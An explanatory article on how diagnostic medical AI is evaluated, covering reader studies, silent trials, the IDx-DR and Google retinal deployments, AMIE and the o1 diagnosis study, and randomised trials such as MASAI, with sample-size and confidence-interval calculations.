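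### Why 3,000 readings are not 3,000 observations

If ten readers each judge 300 cases, the researchers have 3,000 readings per condition but only 300 patients and ten readers. All ten may miss the same faint nodule, which is evidence of one difficult case rather than ten separate failures. Likewise, one reader's caution affects all 300 of that reader's judgments.

If the correlation between two readers' success on the same case is 0.5, the 3,000 readings estimate these ten readers' average accuracy only as precisely as 3,000 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 545, independent readings would. That figure doesn't include the added uncertainty about how other readers would do.

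Comparing the same readers on the same cases removes some of the uncertainty, since a difficult case is usually difficult with or without the AI. But the AI will help some readers more than others, and some cases more than others. In simplified form:

variance of the measured gain = (variation between readers ÷ number of readers) + (variation between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variation ÷ number of readings)

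Adding cases does not reduce the first term. If the AI's benefit varies between readers with a standard deviation of 0.05 in AUC, a study with ten readers has a standard error of at least 0.016, however many cases they read. Many studies have had fewer than ten readers. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a 2014 review, found a median of six.

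Having every reader read every case can also be inefficient, because splitting the readers into groups that read different cases can cover more cases and give a more precise estimate from fewer readings. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022) describes VIPER, a laboratory study of mammograms. In one part, four groups of five readers read a different set of cases per group, so the study covered 80 cancers although each reader saw only 20. The standard error of the AUC was 0.023, from 3,480 readings. With all 20 readers reading the same 30 cancers, it was 0.041, from 8,700 readings by Gallas's count.

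### Lung software tested for the FDA

On 27 May, the FDA (2026) cleared Synapse Lung Nodule AI, Fujifilm software that detects lung nodules on CT scans. According to Innolitics' *Synapse Lung Nodule AI*, 15 radiologists read 300 chest scans from three regions of the United States, 100 with nodules and 200 without. Their results were:

| Measure | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for telling scans with nodules from scans without | 0.768 | 0.835 |
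| Similar measure that also requires the right location | 0.723 | 0.800 |

Neither gain is likely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The second row matters because a radiologist could otherwise get credit for calling a scan abnormal after mistaking a blood vessel for a nodule.

On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 78% and made about three false marks for every four scans. It could still help if it found some nodules that the radiologists would have missed and they dismissed most of the false marks. But a radiologist who stopped searching whenever the software marked nothing would miss some of the nodules that it missed. The average gain across the 15 radiologists can't show whether any of them did this.

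A statistically significant gain may also be too small to matter. Innolitics' *Median LCS / eyonis LCS* describes a study of another lung product, with 16 readers and 480 patients. With the AI, the readers' AUC rose from 0.828 to 0.843 (p = 0.03). This means they would correctly rank about 1.5 more out of every 100 random pairs of one patient with cancer and one without.

### A language model and two doctors at Beth Israel

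The most widely reported comparison of 2026 was between o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and doctors working alone. It did not test doctors using AI. Brodeur and colleagues, who first posted the work in 2024 and published it in *Science* in April 2026, drew their cases from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The two comparison doctors were specialists in internal medicine, although news reports often called the study a contest with emergency doctors.

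The researchers randomly selected 80 patients whom the hospital had admitted over a two-week period, and could retrieve data for 79. For each patient, o1 and the two doctors received the same text from the medical record at three stages:

1. At triage, they saw the nurse's notes, including age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis.
2. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, they saw the history, examination, laboratory results, imaging reports and the doctor's reasoning.
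3. On admission, they saw the admitting team's notes, including its assessment and plan.

At each stage they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other internists had read the complete record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. The two then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. Another language model had put all the lists into the same format. When asked to guess the source, both internists answered "can't tell" for about 84% of the lists.

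The table gives the share of lists containing the correct diagnosis or something very close:

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 66% | 54% | 48% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| Admission | 80% | 76% | 68% |

According to epocrates, the *Science* version has 76 patients and almost the same triage result, with o1 scoring 67.1% and the doctors 55.3% and 50.0%.

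This is good evidence that o1 could suggest diagnoses from real, untidy notes at least as well as these two doctors, but much weaker evidence about doctors in general. After the emergency doctor's evaluation, the two doctors' scores were ten points apart, slightly more than the gap between o1 and the better of them. On admission, o1's lead over that doctor was three patients. A study in China, *Performance evaluation of large language models*, did test emergency doctors, though junior ones. Its 15 doctors made the right main diagnosis in 77.5% of 154 real cases, and the best of five language models did so in 90%. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these results probably understate what AI can now do with the same text.

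The Beth Israel study could not show what would have happened to the patients. Neither side examined anyone, ordered a test or chose a treatment. A list of five diagnoses earned full credit even if four were wrong, though in practice doctors might order tests to rule those four out. By the later stages, other doctors had already gathered the evidence and written down their own conclusions. The sample also left out everyone the hospital sent home, so it can't show whether o1 would have caught a serious illness that doctors had dismissed. Adam Rodman was a senior researcher on the study and one of the two internists who scored the lists. He told Narang for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that good diagnostic performance does not mean that deploying a model improves care.

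Emergency departments also have to decide who needs attention first, a different task from diagnosis. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared urgency ratings from seven language models with doctors' ratings for 39,375 patients in Greece. The best models matched the doctors' ratings in 62% of cases. The doctors' ratings were the reference standard, so some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' errors.

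### When people have to ask the right question

At Beth Israel, the researchers gave o1 a record that professionals had compiled. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the information. They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked what conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they normally would, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

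When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. Participants without a model chose the right action about as often as those with one, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

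The conversations show that accuracy was lost at two points. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave incomplete information. Second, even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants left it out of their answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those that participants finally listed, so participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

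The models also failed sometimes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

Bean and colleagues also tested whether exam questions or simulated patients could substitute for human participants. Models could score above 80% on relevant exam questions while participants using them scored below 20%. When another language model played the patient, results were better than with real people and only weakly correlated with theirs.

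The participants were not doctors, and they were acting out a scenario rather than describing their own symptoms. Clinicians know which details matter, so their accuracy should fall less far below the model's. But clinical training does not remove the problem, since the doctors scored 76% with a model that scored 92% alone. Newer models may ask better follow-up questions, but researchers can check this only by testing the models with people.

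### Why behaviour in a study may differ from behaviour at work

Readers in an enriched study soon notice that disease is common and become more likely to report it. VIPER tested this by giving readers sets of mammograms in which 11%, 29% or 50% of the women had cancer. As the share rose, readers flagged more of the cancers and more of the healthy women, but their AUC hardly changed. A reader study's AUC may therefore be a better guide to practice than its sensitivity or specificity.

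Most readers also work without interruptions or a queue of waiting patients. They know that researchers are checking their answers, and that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. Careful readers might catch more of the AI's mistakes than they would on a busy night shift, making the product look safer. They might also need its help less, making it look less useful. A study lasting a few weeks can't show whether clinicians come to trust the AI more or lose skill after years of use.

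VIPER allows a rare comparison between the laboratory and the clinic. Its images came from DMIST, a trial of 42,760 women that compared digital mammography with film. Among women with dense breasts, DMIST found an AUC of 0.78 for digital and 0.68 for film. VIPER, a well-designed reader study using images from 716 women, found no difference. Chance or case selection could explain the disagreement, and neither study involved AI.

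### What reader studies do well

Reader studies also need far fewer patients than trials. VIPER included 716 women, fewer than 2% of the number in the DMIST trial. For a rare disease, a trial in routine care may need too many patients to be feasible, whereas a reader study can draw its ill patients from old records.

The patients have already had their care, so a wrong answer harms nobody. Researchers can therefore test a product whose risks they do not yet understand. In a separate experiment, they can also measure automation bias by deliberately showing clinicians wrong advice, which would be unethical with current patients.

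Reader studies also control the comparison tightly, because the same clinician judges the same patient with and without the AI, so differences in skill or illness cannot explain the result. Researchers can also time each reading. In a study of V5med Lung AI with 16 radiologists and 340 scans, summarised in Innolitics' *K242919*, the average reading time fell from 133 seconds to about 115 while accuracy rose. If readers instead slow down, or keep missing nodules that the software left unmarked, the developer can redesign the display and test it again before any patient depends on it.

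## Prospective accuracy studies and silent trials

Reader studies use stored cases, so someone has already taken each image, judged it usable and filed it. In a prospective accuracy study, researchers enrol patients first and then run both the software and the reference standard on each one, so anything that goes wrong along the way counts in the results. A silent trial is a prospective study in which the people treating the patients cannot see the software's output. It is also called a silent evaluation, shadow trial or shadow evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*).

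### What goes wrong with new patients

Some inputs arrive late or not at all, like the blood counts that the newer Epic sepsis model had to wait for. Others arrive but are unusable. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* reports that, in a Temple University study, retinal photographs from nine primary care settings were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A developer whose stored images all came from eye clinics would underestimate how often this happens in primary care.

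A correct result can come after the patient has gone home, and software that ran well on a developer's computer can crash on a hospital's network. The people tested may also change, because once a test takes minutes and needs no specialist, staff will offer it to patients they would not have referred. These patients are usually healthier, so the positive predictive value falls even if the software works as well as before.

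As with stored cases, researchers should count every eligible patient, including those for whom the software gives no result. The clinic also needs a plan for those patients.

### How to run a silent trial

A silent trial starts with a locked model and follows five steps:

1. Engineers connect the model to the hospital's live data, at the point in a patient's care where the product would run. A tidied overnight export would hide missing inputs and delays.
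2. They hide the output from everyone who treats the patients or decides their final diagnosis. This includes indirect signs, such as a scan moving up the radiologist's worklist.
3. The system records each prediction with the time, the model version and the inputs. It also records every case in which it produced nothing.
4. Researchers wait for the diagnoses and compare them with the predictions. The recorded times show whether a warning came before clinicians had already acted.
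5. The hospital applies criteria for going ahead or stopping that it wrote down before the trial.

Writing the criteria first matters because a team that has spent a year on a project can usually find a reason to continue. For software that looks for collapsed lungs on emergency X-rays, a hospital might choose these:

| Measure | Go ahead if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The whole 95% confidence interval is above 80% | The whole interval is below 80% |
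| X-rays with no result | Fewer than 2% | More than 10% |
| Time to result | 95% arrive within 5 minutes | Fewer than 75% arrive within 5 minutes |
| False alarms | At most 6 a day | More than 15 a day |

If any result falls between passing and failing, the hospital fixes the fault or extends the trial. With 139 patients who have a collapsed lung, a measured sensitivity of 90% would pass because its confidence interval runs from about 84% to 94%, but 85% would not because its interval starts at 78%. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung and the department takes 100 X-rays a day, finding 139 of them takes about ten weeks.

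A silent trial is usually easier to approve than one that changes care. In the United States it typically qualifies for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, but the ethics board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites another review that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation and wide differences in how researchers report it. A buyer should therefore ask a developer who mentions a silent trial which of the five steps it included.

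### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how one such trial revealed a model's failure at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model was meant to predict from an early ultrasound which infants' kidneys would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Most cases resolve, but identifying those that need surgery can involve catheters and radioactive tracers.

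The model had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data. The researchers then ran it silently from August to December 2020 on 523 new kidney scans from 150 patients, and the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The model flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100%, which would have looked excellent on its own.

The team considered three possible causes: the new patients were younger, a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different even after the same processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The problem was the file format. The original images were JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, and the new ones were PNGs, so no test on the original files could have revealed the problem. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the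 AUC rose to 0.85.

The repaired model still flagged about two-thirds of the kidneys that did not need surgery, so its threshold had not transferred well. By then the team had also tried several fixes on the same 523 scans, which had in effect become a tuning set. Kwong and colleagues sensibly retrained the model on all the data collected so far and ran a second silent trial on 711 scans from 202 new patients. The AUC was 0.91, the sensitivity 97% and the specificity 54%. Only 28 of those patients had an obstructed kidney, so the sensitivity is less certain than the number of scans suggests.

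Hiding the output also protected the reference standard. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, the predictions might have led them to operate on some children, and the model would then have appeared to be right.

### When a hidden prediction suggests danger

Suppose the software that detects collapsed lungs has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In a department that takes 100 X-rays a day, it will raise about seven alarms, of which two are correct. The treating doctors will probably spot most of the real cases themselves, but the software will eventually flag a patient they are about to send home.

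One policy in silent trials is never to act on the software's output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation of chest X-ray software in which nobody treating the patients saw the output, staff reviewed it afterwards, and the design ruled out any action on individual patients. This policy makes sense because most alarms may be false, and passing them all on would amount to deploying the product before testing it. It also means patients get the care they would have had without the trial.

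The argument is weaker once a person has looked at the image. If a reviewer opens a flagged X-ray and sees an untreated collapsed lung, the hospital has a clinician's finding rather than just an untested prediction, and keeping it from the treating doctor is very hard to defend. The protocol should therefore specify which alarms someone will review, who will do it, how soon, and which findings warrant a call to the ward. A weekly review may be soon enough for a possible lung cancer but is too late for a collapsed lung. The hospital also needs a way to trace the patient, such as a coded list that it holds itself. The British evaluation used anonymised data, which protects privacy but can make it impossible to warn anyone.

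Acting on alarms complicates the analysis, so researchers who do this keep the original prediction and its timestamp, and report how often they intervened. To avoid verification bias, reviewers should check a random sample of the patients the software cleared, in addition to those it flagged.

### The IDx-DR trial as a model of design

The 2018 trial of IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic retinopathy in primary care, hid the software's output as thoroughly as a silent trial does. Even the readers in Wisconsin and the statisticians could not see it.

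The trial also set its performance goals beforehand, with two figures for each measure:

| | Value to rule out | Value used for planning | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8% to 91.2%) |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%) |

The trial had to rule out both values in the first column to succeed, and it did so comfortably. The interval for specificity, but not for sensitivity, also lies entirely above the planning value. Abràmoff and colleagues had calculated that they needed 149 people with more than mild retinopathy, and the trial analysed 198.

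The camera operators followed a fixed procedure when the software rejected their photographs. They tried up to three times, then widened the patient's pupils with drops and tried up to three more times. About 65% of participants succeeded at the first attempt, and 96% eventually got a result. But nearly a quarter needed the drops, so a practice that doesn't use them should expect many more failures.

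Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed the procedures. The reading centre could not fully grade 40 of them, and the software gave no result for 33 more, which left 819. The researchers calculated a worst case by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40 ungraded people. Sensitivity would then have been 80.7%, with a confidence interval starting at 76.7%, still above the value the trial aimed to rule out. This is a good way to handle missing diagnoses, and few studies do it. But the calculation leaves out the 33 people without a software result, so the true worst case is lower.

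Of the 73 people left out of the analysis, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that could not be graded, compared with 10% of those analysed. Black participants made up 47% of the people left out and 28% of those analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant difference by race, but comparing these two percentages gives a p-value of about 0.001. The software's accuracy did not differ significantly between racial groups among the people analysed, but it could not be checked for those left out.

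Most of the missed cases were less severe. IDx-DR flagged 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form. The trial's reference standard also had a limit, because expert readers working from photographs identified only six of the 19 people whose optical coherence tomography scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19. When the researchers added these scans to the reference standard, sensitivity was 85.9%.

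Later developers can still copy most of this design, including the outside reading centre, the locked model, the newly trained operators and the published count of failures. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also compared AEYE-DS with a panel of experts at a reading centre. But the original trial's figures apply to one version of the software with one camera. When the company, now called Digital Diagnostics, paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera, it ran a new trial at eight primary care practices in 2023. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, the new camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. The team publicly registered its endpoints on 29 March, nearly four weeks after enrolment began, though it would have been better to register them before enrolling the first patient.

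Other trials of autonomous retinal AI have measured screening completion and clinic productivity instead of accuracy. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found both a randomised trial and post-release evidence for IDx-DR, listed under its newer name, LumineticsCore. Many competing products have weaker evidence. The strongest evidence for SELENA+ and Medios AI was a silent study, and for OphtAI and MONA DR it was retrospective.

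### Google's retinal software in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen for diabetic retinopathy and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the photos away, and a result could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give a result in ten minutes, and it had been more than 90% accurate in earlier tests. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the software at eleven clinics.

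MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the developers had set the software to refuse pictures below a certain quality. Refusing a poor picture is safer than guessing, but the clinic then told the patient to see a specialist on another day, which could mean lost wages and a long journey. Some nurses believed that the rejected pictures showed healthy eyes.

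The software also had to send every image over the internet. Poor connections at some clinics made this so slow that one nurse reported screening only ten patients in the first two hours, while other patients had been waiting since six in the morning. None of this affects sensitivity or specificity as researchers usually calculate them.

The fieldwork led the team to amend the protocol of the accuracy study then under way, according to Beede (2020) in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Eye specialists now reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records, rather than the clinic automatically referring every patient with a rejected image. This spared some people a journey, but the software still depended on specialists.

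Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, report the accuracy study, which included 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The trial was not silent. Patients received the result on the spot, and as a safeguard regional retina specialists checked every image. Measured against a separate panel of specialists, the results for sight-threatening disease were:

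| | Software | Specialists checking the images |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), which is strong evidence that the software could read pictures from ordinary Thai clinics at least as well as the specialists who would otherwise have read them. However, the confidence interval for overall accuracy, 93.0% to 96.2%, is about three times as wide as 7,651 independently checked patients would give. Perhaps the panel diagnosed only some of the patients, or the analysis allowed for differences between clinics.

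The study excluded people whose eyes could not be photographed. Its total of 2,412 referrals, or 31.5% of patients, combined those for retinopathy, swelling of the retina, ungradable images and poor eyesight. A health ministry planning a national programme would want a separate count for each reason, because adding specialists would not prevent ungradable images caused by bad lighting.

Google reports that the model has since supported more than 600,000 screenings around the world. This shows that clinics will use the model, but it doesn't measure how many images the model rejected, how much disease it missed or how many of the people it referred reached a specialist. The scoping review of ophthalmic products found no published evidence on Google's product from after its release.

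### AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess

Software that talks to patients is harder to test because its output can't be hidden from them. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a Google system built on a language model, interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between April and November 2025. Google's parent company funded the study, and Google and hospital staff co-wrote the paper.

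Patients with urgent, non-emergency appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched each chat live through a shared screen, ready to stop it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. Afterwards the same doctor corrected any errors with the patient. The clinician due to see the patient received the transcript and a summary. The study had no comparison group.

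The practice had 1,452 urgent visits in that period, and 114 patients began the study. Twelve dropped out because of technical problems, departures from the protocol or system failures, and two were found to be ineligible, which left 100. The researchers had excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, and anyone who had no computer or whose main language was not English. Participants were also younger than the practice's usual urgent patients. After 50 chats, the system had become so slow that the team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. The switch was reasonable in a feasibility study, but the results therefore combine two versions of the system.

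Eight weeks after each appointment, three doctors at the hospital worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's records without seeing AMIE's suggestions. AMIE's suggestions included that diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 88 (90%) of the 98 cases in which the patient attended the appointment. A match was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and was the first in 56%.

The 90% figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on clinicians' judgment. Those clinicians had received AMIE's suggestions before the appointment, and in 44 of the 60 cases with a completed survey they had been able to read them. AMIE could therefore have influenced the diagnoses the researchers scored it against. Its accuracy tended to be higher in those 52 cases, though they may have been easier. Accuracy was still high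 in the 46 cases where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

Other doctors, who did not know which was which, rated AMIE's suggested diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and use AMIE's transcript.

### What zero safety stops can rule out

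The supervising doctors did not stop any of the 100 chats, but they stepped in with a remark three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

Zero events in 100 patients does not mean zero risk. If each chat has a probability p of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

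(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

The study therefore rules out a rate above about 3%, or one chat in 33. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients, so ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients without an event. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 37% chance of no stops in a study of this size, and a service that handled a million chats a year would have 10,000 dangerous ones.

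Even the 3% limit depends on generous assumptions. It pools the two Gemini models, and about 50 chats with each can rule out only a rate above roughly 6%. It also assumes that the supervisors recognised every dangerous chat. If they would have caught only half, the limit for the whole study doubles to about 6%. The limit applies only to patients like those in the study. Staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send someone with a heart attack to hospital.

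Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) acknowledge in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* that without a comparison group, the study can't support claims about how much AMIE improves on ordinary care. Google plans to address this in a randomised study across the United States with Included Health, a virtual care provider. The study was awaiting ethics approval when Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it on 3 February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, and in March Google still described its larger controlled studies as forthcoming.

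## Designing randomised trials of diagnostic AI

In a randomised trial of an AI product, chance decides which patients get the AI, so researchers can judge whether it helps by comparing patients with and without it over the same period. The simplest alternative is to compare patients' outcomes before and after a hospital installs the product, but other things that change in the meantime can also affect those outcomes.

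### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after.

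Relying on the AI may have weakened the doctors' skills, but according to the review, a seasonal effect, a longer trend or a change in the patients could also explain the drop. If doctors saved the AI for patients they thought likely to have growths, they would have found fewer adenomas in the remaining procedures even with no loss of skill.

Before-and-after comparisons can also make a product look better than it is. A hospital may buy sepsis software because it had an unusually bad year. If that year was partly bad luck, the next will probably be better whatever the hospital installs.

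Statisticians can adjust for recorded differences between groups, such as patients' ages. Randomisation also balances unrecorded differences, apart from chance variation that statisticians can calculate. But it can't make up for missing outcomes or ensure that clinicians use the AI.

### Patients, clinicians, clinics or dates

Randomising individual patients requires the smallest sample, but the same clinicians then usually treat both groups. A radiologist who has seen the AI mark faint specks of calcium on hundreds of mammograms may start noticing them without help. This effect, known as contamination, improves care in the control group and shrinks the measured benefit.

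Researchers can reduce contamination by randomising clinicians or whole clinics, which is called cluster randomisation. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial that randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients. The AI checked electrocardiograms for signs of a weak heart pump. Teams with the AI diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, and the other teams in 1.6%.

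In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital starts without the AI and switches to it on a randomly chosen date. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one at four stroke centres, where software looked for blocked arteries on CT scans and a messaging system alerted the team. Among 243 treated patients, clot removal started about 11 minutes sooner. The hospitals introduced the AI and the messaging together, so the trial could not show how much each contributed. It was also too small to show whether patients recovered better.

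| What chance assigns | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Needs the fewest patients | Clinicians may carry lessons between groups |
| Clinicians | Each clinician works in one group | Colleagues share advice and patients |
| Clinics | Little contact between groups | Needs more patients; a few unusual clinics can unbalance the groups |
| Rollout dates | Every clinic eventually gets the AI | Most patients with the AI come from later months, so analysts must separate its effect from other changes over time |

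Some researchers have both the AI and radiologists read every image instead of assigning participants to groups. ScreenTrustCAD, a mammography study summarised in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found that one radiologist plus AI detected at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. This paired design measures detection efficiently. But a woman whose cancer either method finds will receive treatment, so the study can't show what would have happened to her under the other method alone.

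### How many patients a trial needs

Suppose 2.0% of patients have a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission, and researchers hope the AI will lower this to 1.5%. They need to choose two probabilities. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when none exists. The power, often 80%, is the chance of detecting the hoped-for difference if it is real. These choices give the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

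patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An arm is one of the groups in the trial, p₁ is the rate of bad outcomes without the AI, and p₂ is the rate with it. Setting p₁ to 0.020 and p₂ to 0.015 gives about 10,800 patients per arm. At that size, the expected number of bad outcomes would be only 216 in the arm without the AI and 162 in the arm with it. Detecting a fall half as large, from 2.0% to 1.75%, would take about 46,200 patients per arm.

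The formula assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. In a cluster trial they are correlated, because a clinician's skill and habits affect all of that clinician's patients. The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clusters. Even an ICC of 0.01 can reflect substantial differences between clinicians. With a bad-outcome rate of 2%, it means that clinicians' underlying rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points.

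To allow for clustering, researchers multiply the sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (patients per cluster − 1) × ICC

With 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 89 × 0.01, or 1.89. The trial now needs about 20,400 patients per arm, treated by about 227 clinicians. Each additional patient from the same clinician adds less information. At this ICC, one clinician's patients can never provide as much information as 100 independent patients, so the trial needs more than 108 clinicians per arm however many patients each one sees.

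Contamination can increase the required sample size more than clustering does. If clinicians in a patient-randomised trial carried a third of the AI's benefit over to their control patients, the control rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.83%. Detecting the remaining difference would take about 23,200 patients per arm, more than the cluster trial needs. With less contamination, randomising patients would require a smaller sample than the cluster trial.

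### The MASAI mammography trial

MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomised 105,934 Swedish women between April 2021 and December 2022. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and the Swedish government funded it. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the design and first results in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*.

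Women came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden, and only 172 opted out. After a radiographer took the images, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each woman to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in.

The AI, Transpara version 1.7.0 from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on those scoring 8 or more. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the marks. They made the final decision on whether to call a woman back for more tests.

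The same 16 radiologists read for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. This prevented the best readers from choosing one group, but it did not prevent contamination. The trial would have understated AI's benefit if using AI had improved the radiologists' unaided reading, and it could have hidden some of AI's harm if using it had made them less careful.

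Lång and colleagues' planned safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052), and the AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported detection and workload for the full trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the main result in January 2026.

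| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |

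The AI failed to score 368 examinations in its group, mostly because of software faults, and radiologists read those in the usual way. The researchers still counted these women in the AI group. This kind of analysis, called intention-to-treat, keeps everyone in their assigned group, which preserves the balance that randomisation created.

The increase in detection is unlikely to be due to chance, and it came with almost no extra false alarms. But finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's primary outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be more aggressive, and some can be seen on the earlier mammogram in retrospect.

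### Why MASAI did not establish a 12% reduction

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set amount. This design suits a product that saves labour, because a screening programme short of radiologists would benefit from doing equally well with far fewer readings. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20.

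To succeed, the trial needed the upper end of its confidence interval to be below 1.20. It was 1.18, so the trial passed narrowly. To show that the AI reduced interval cancers, the trial would have needed an upper end below 1.00. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which at the control group's rate is between 62 fewer and 32 more per 100,000 women.

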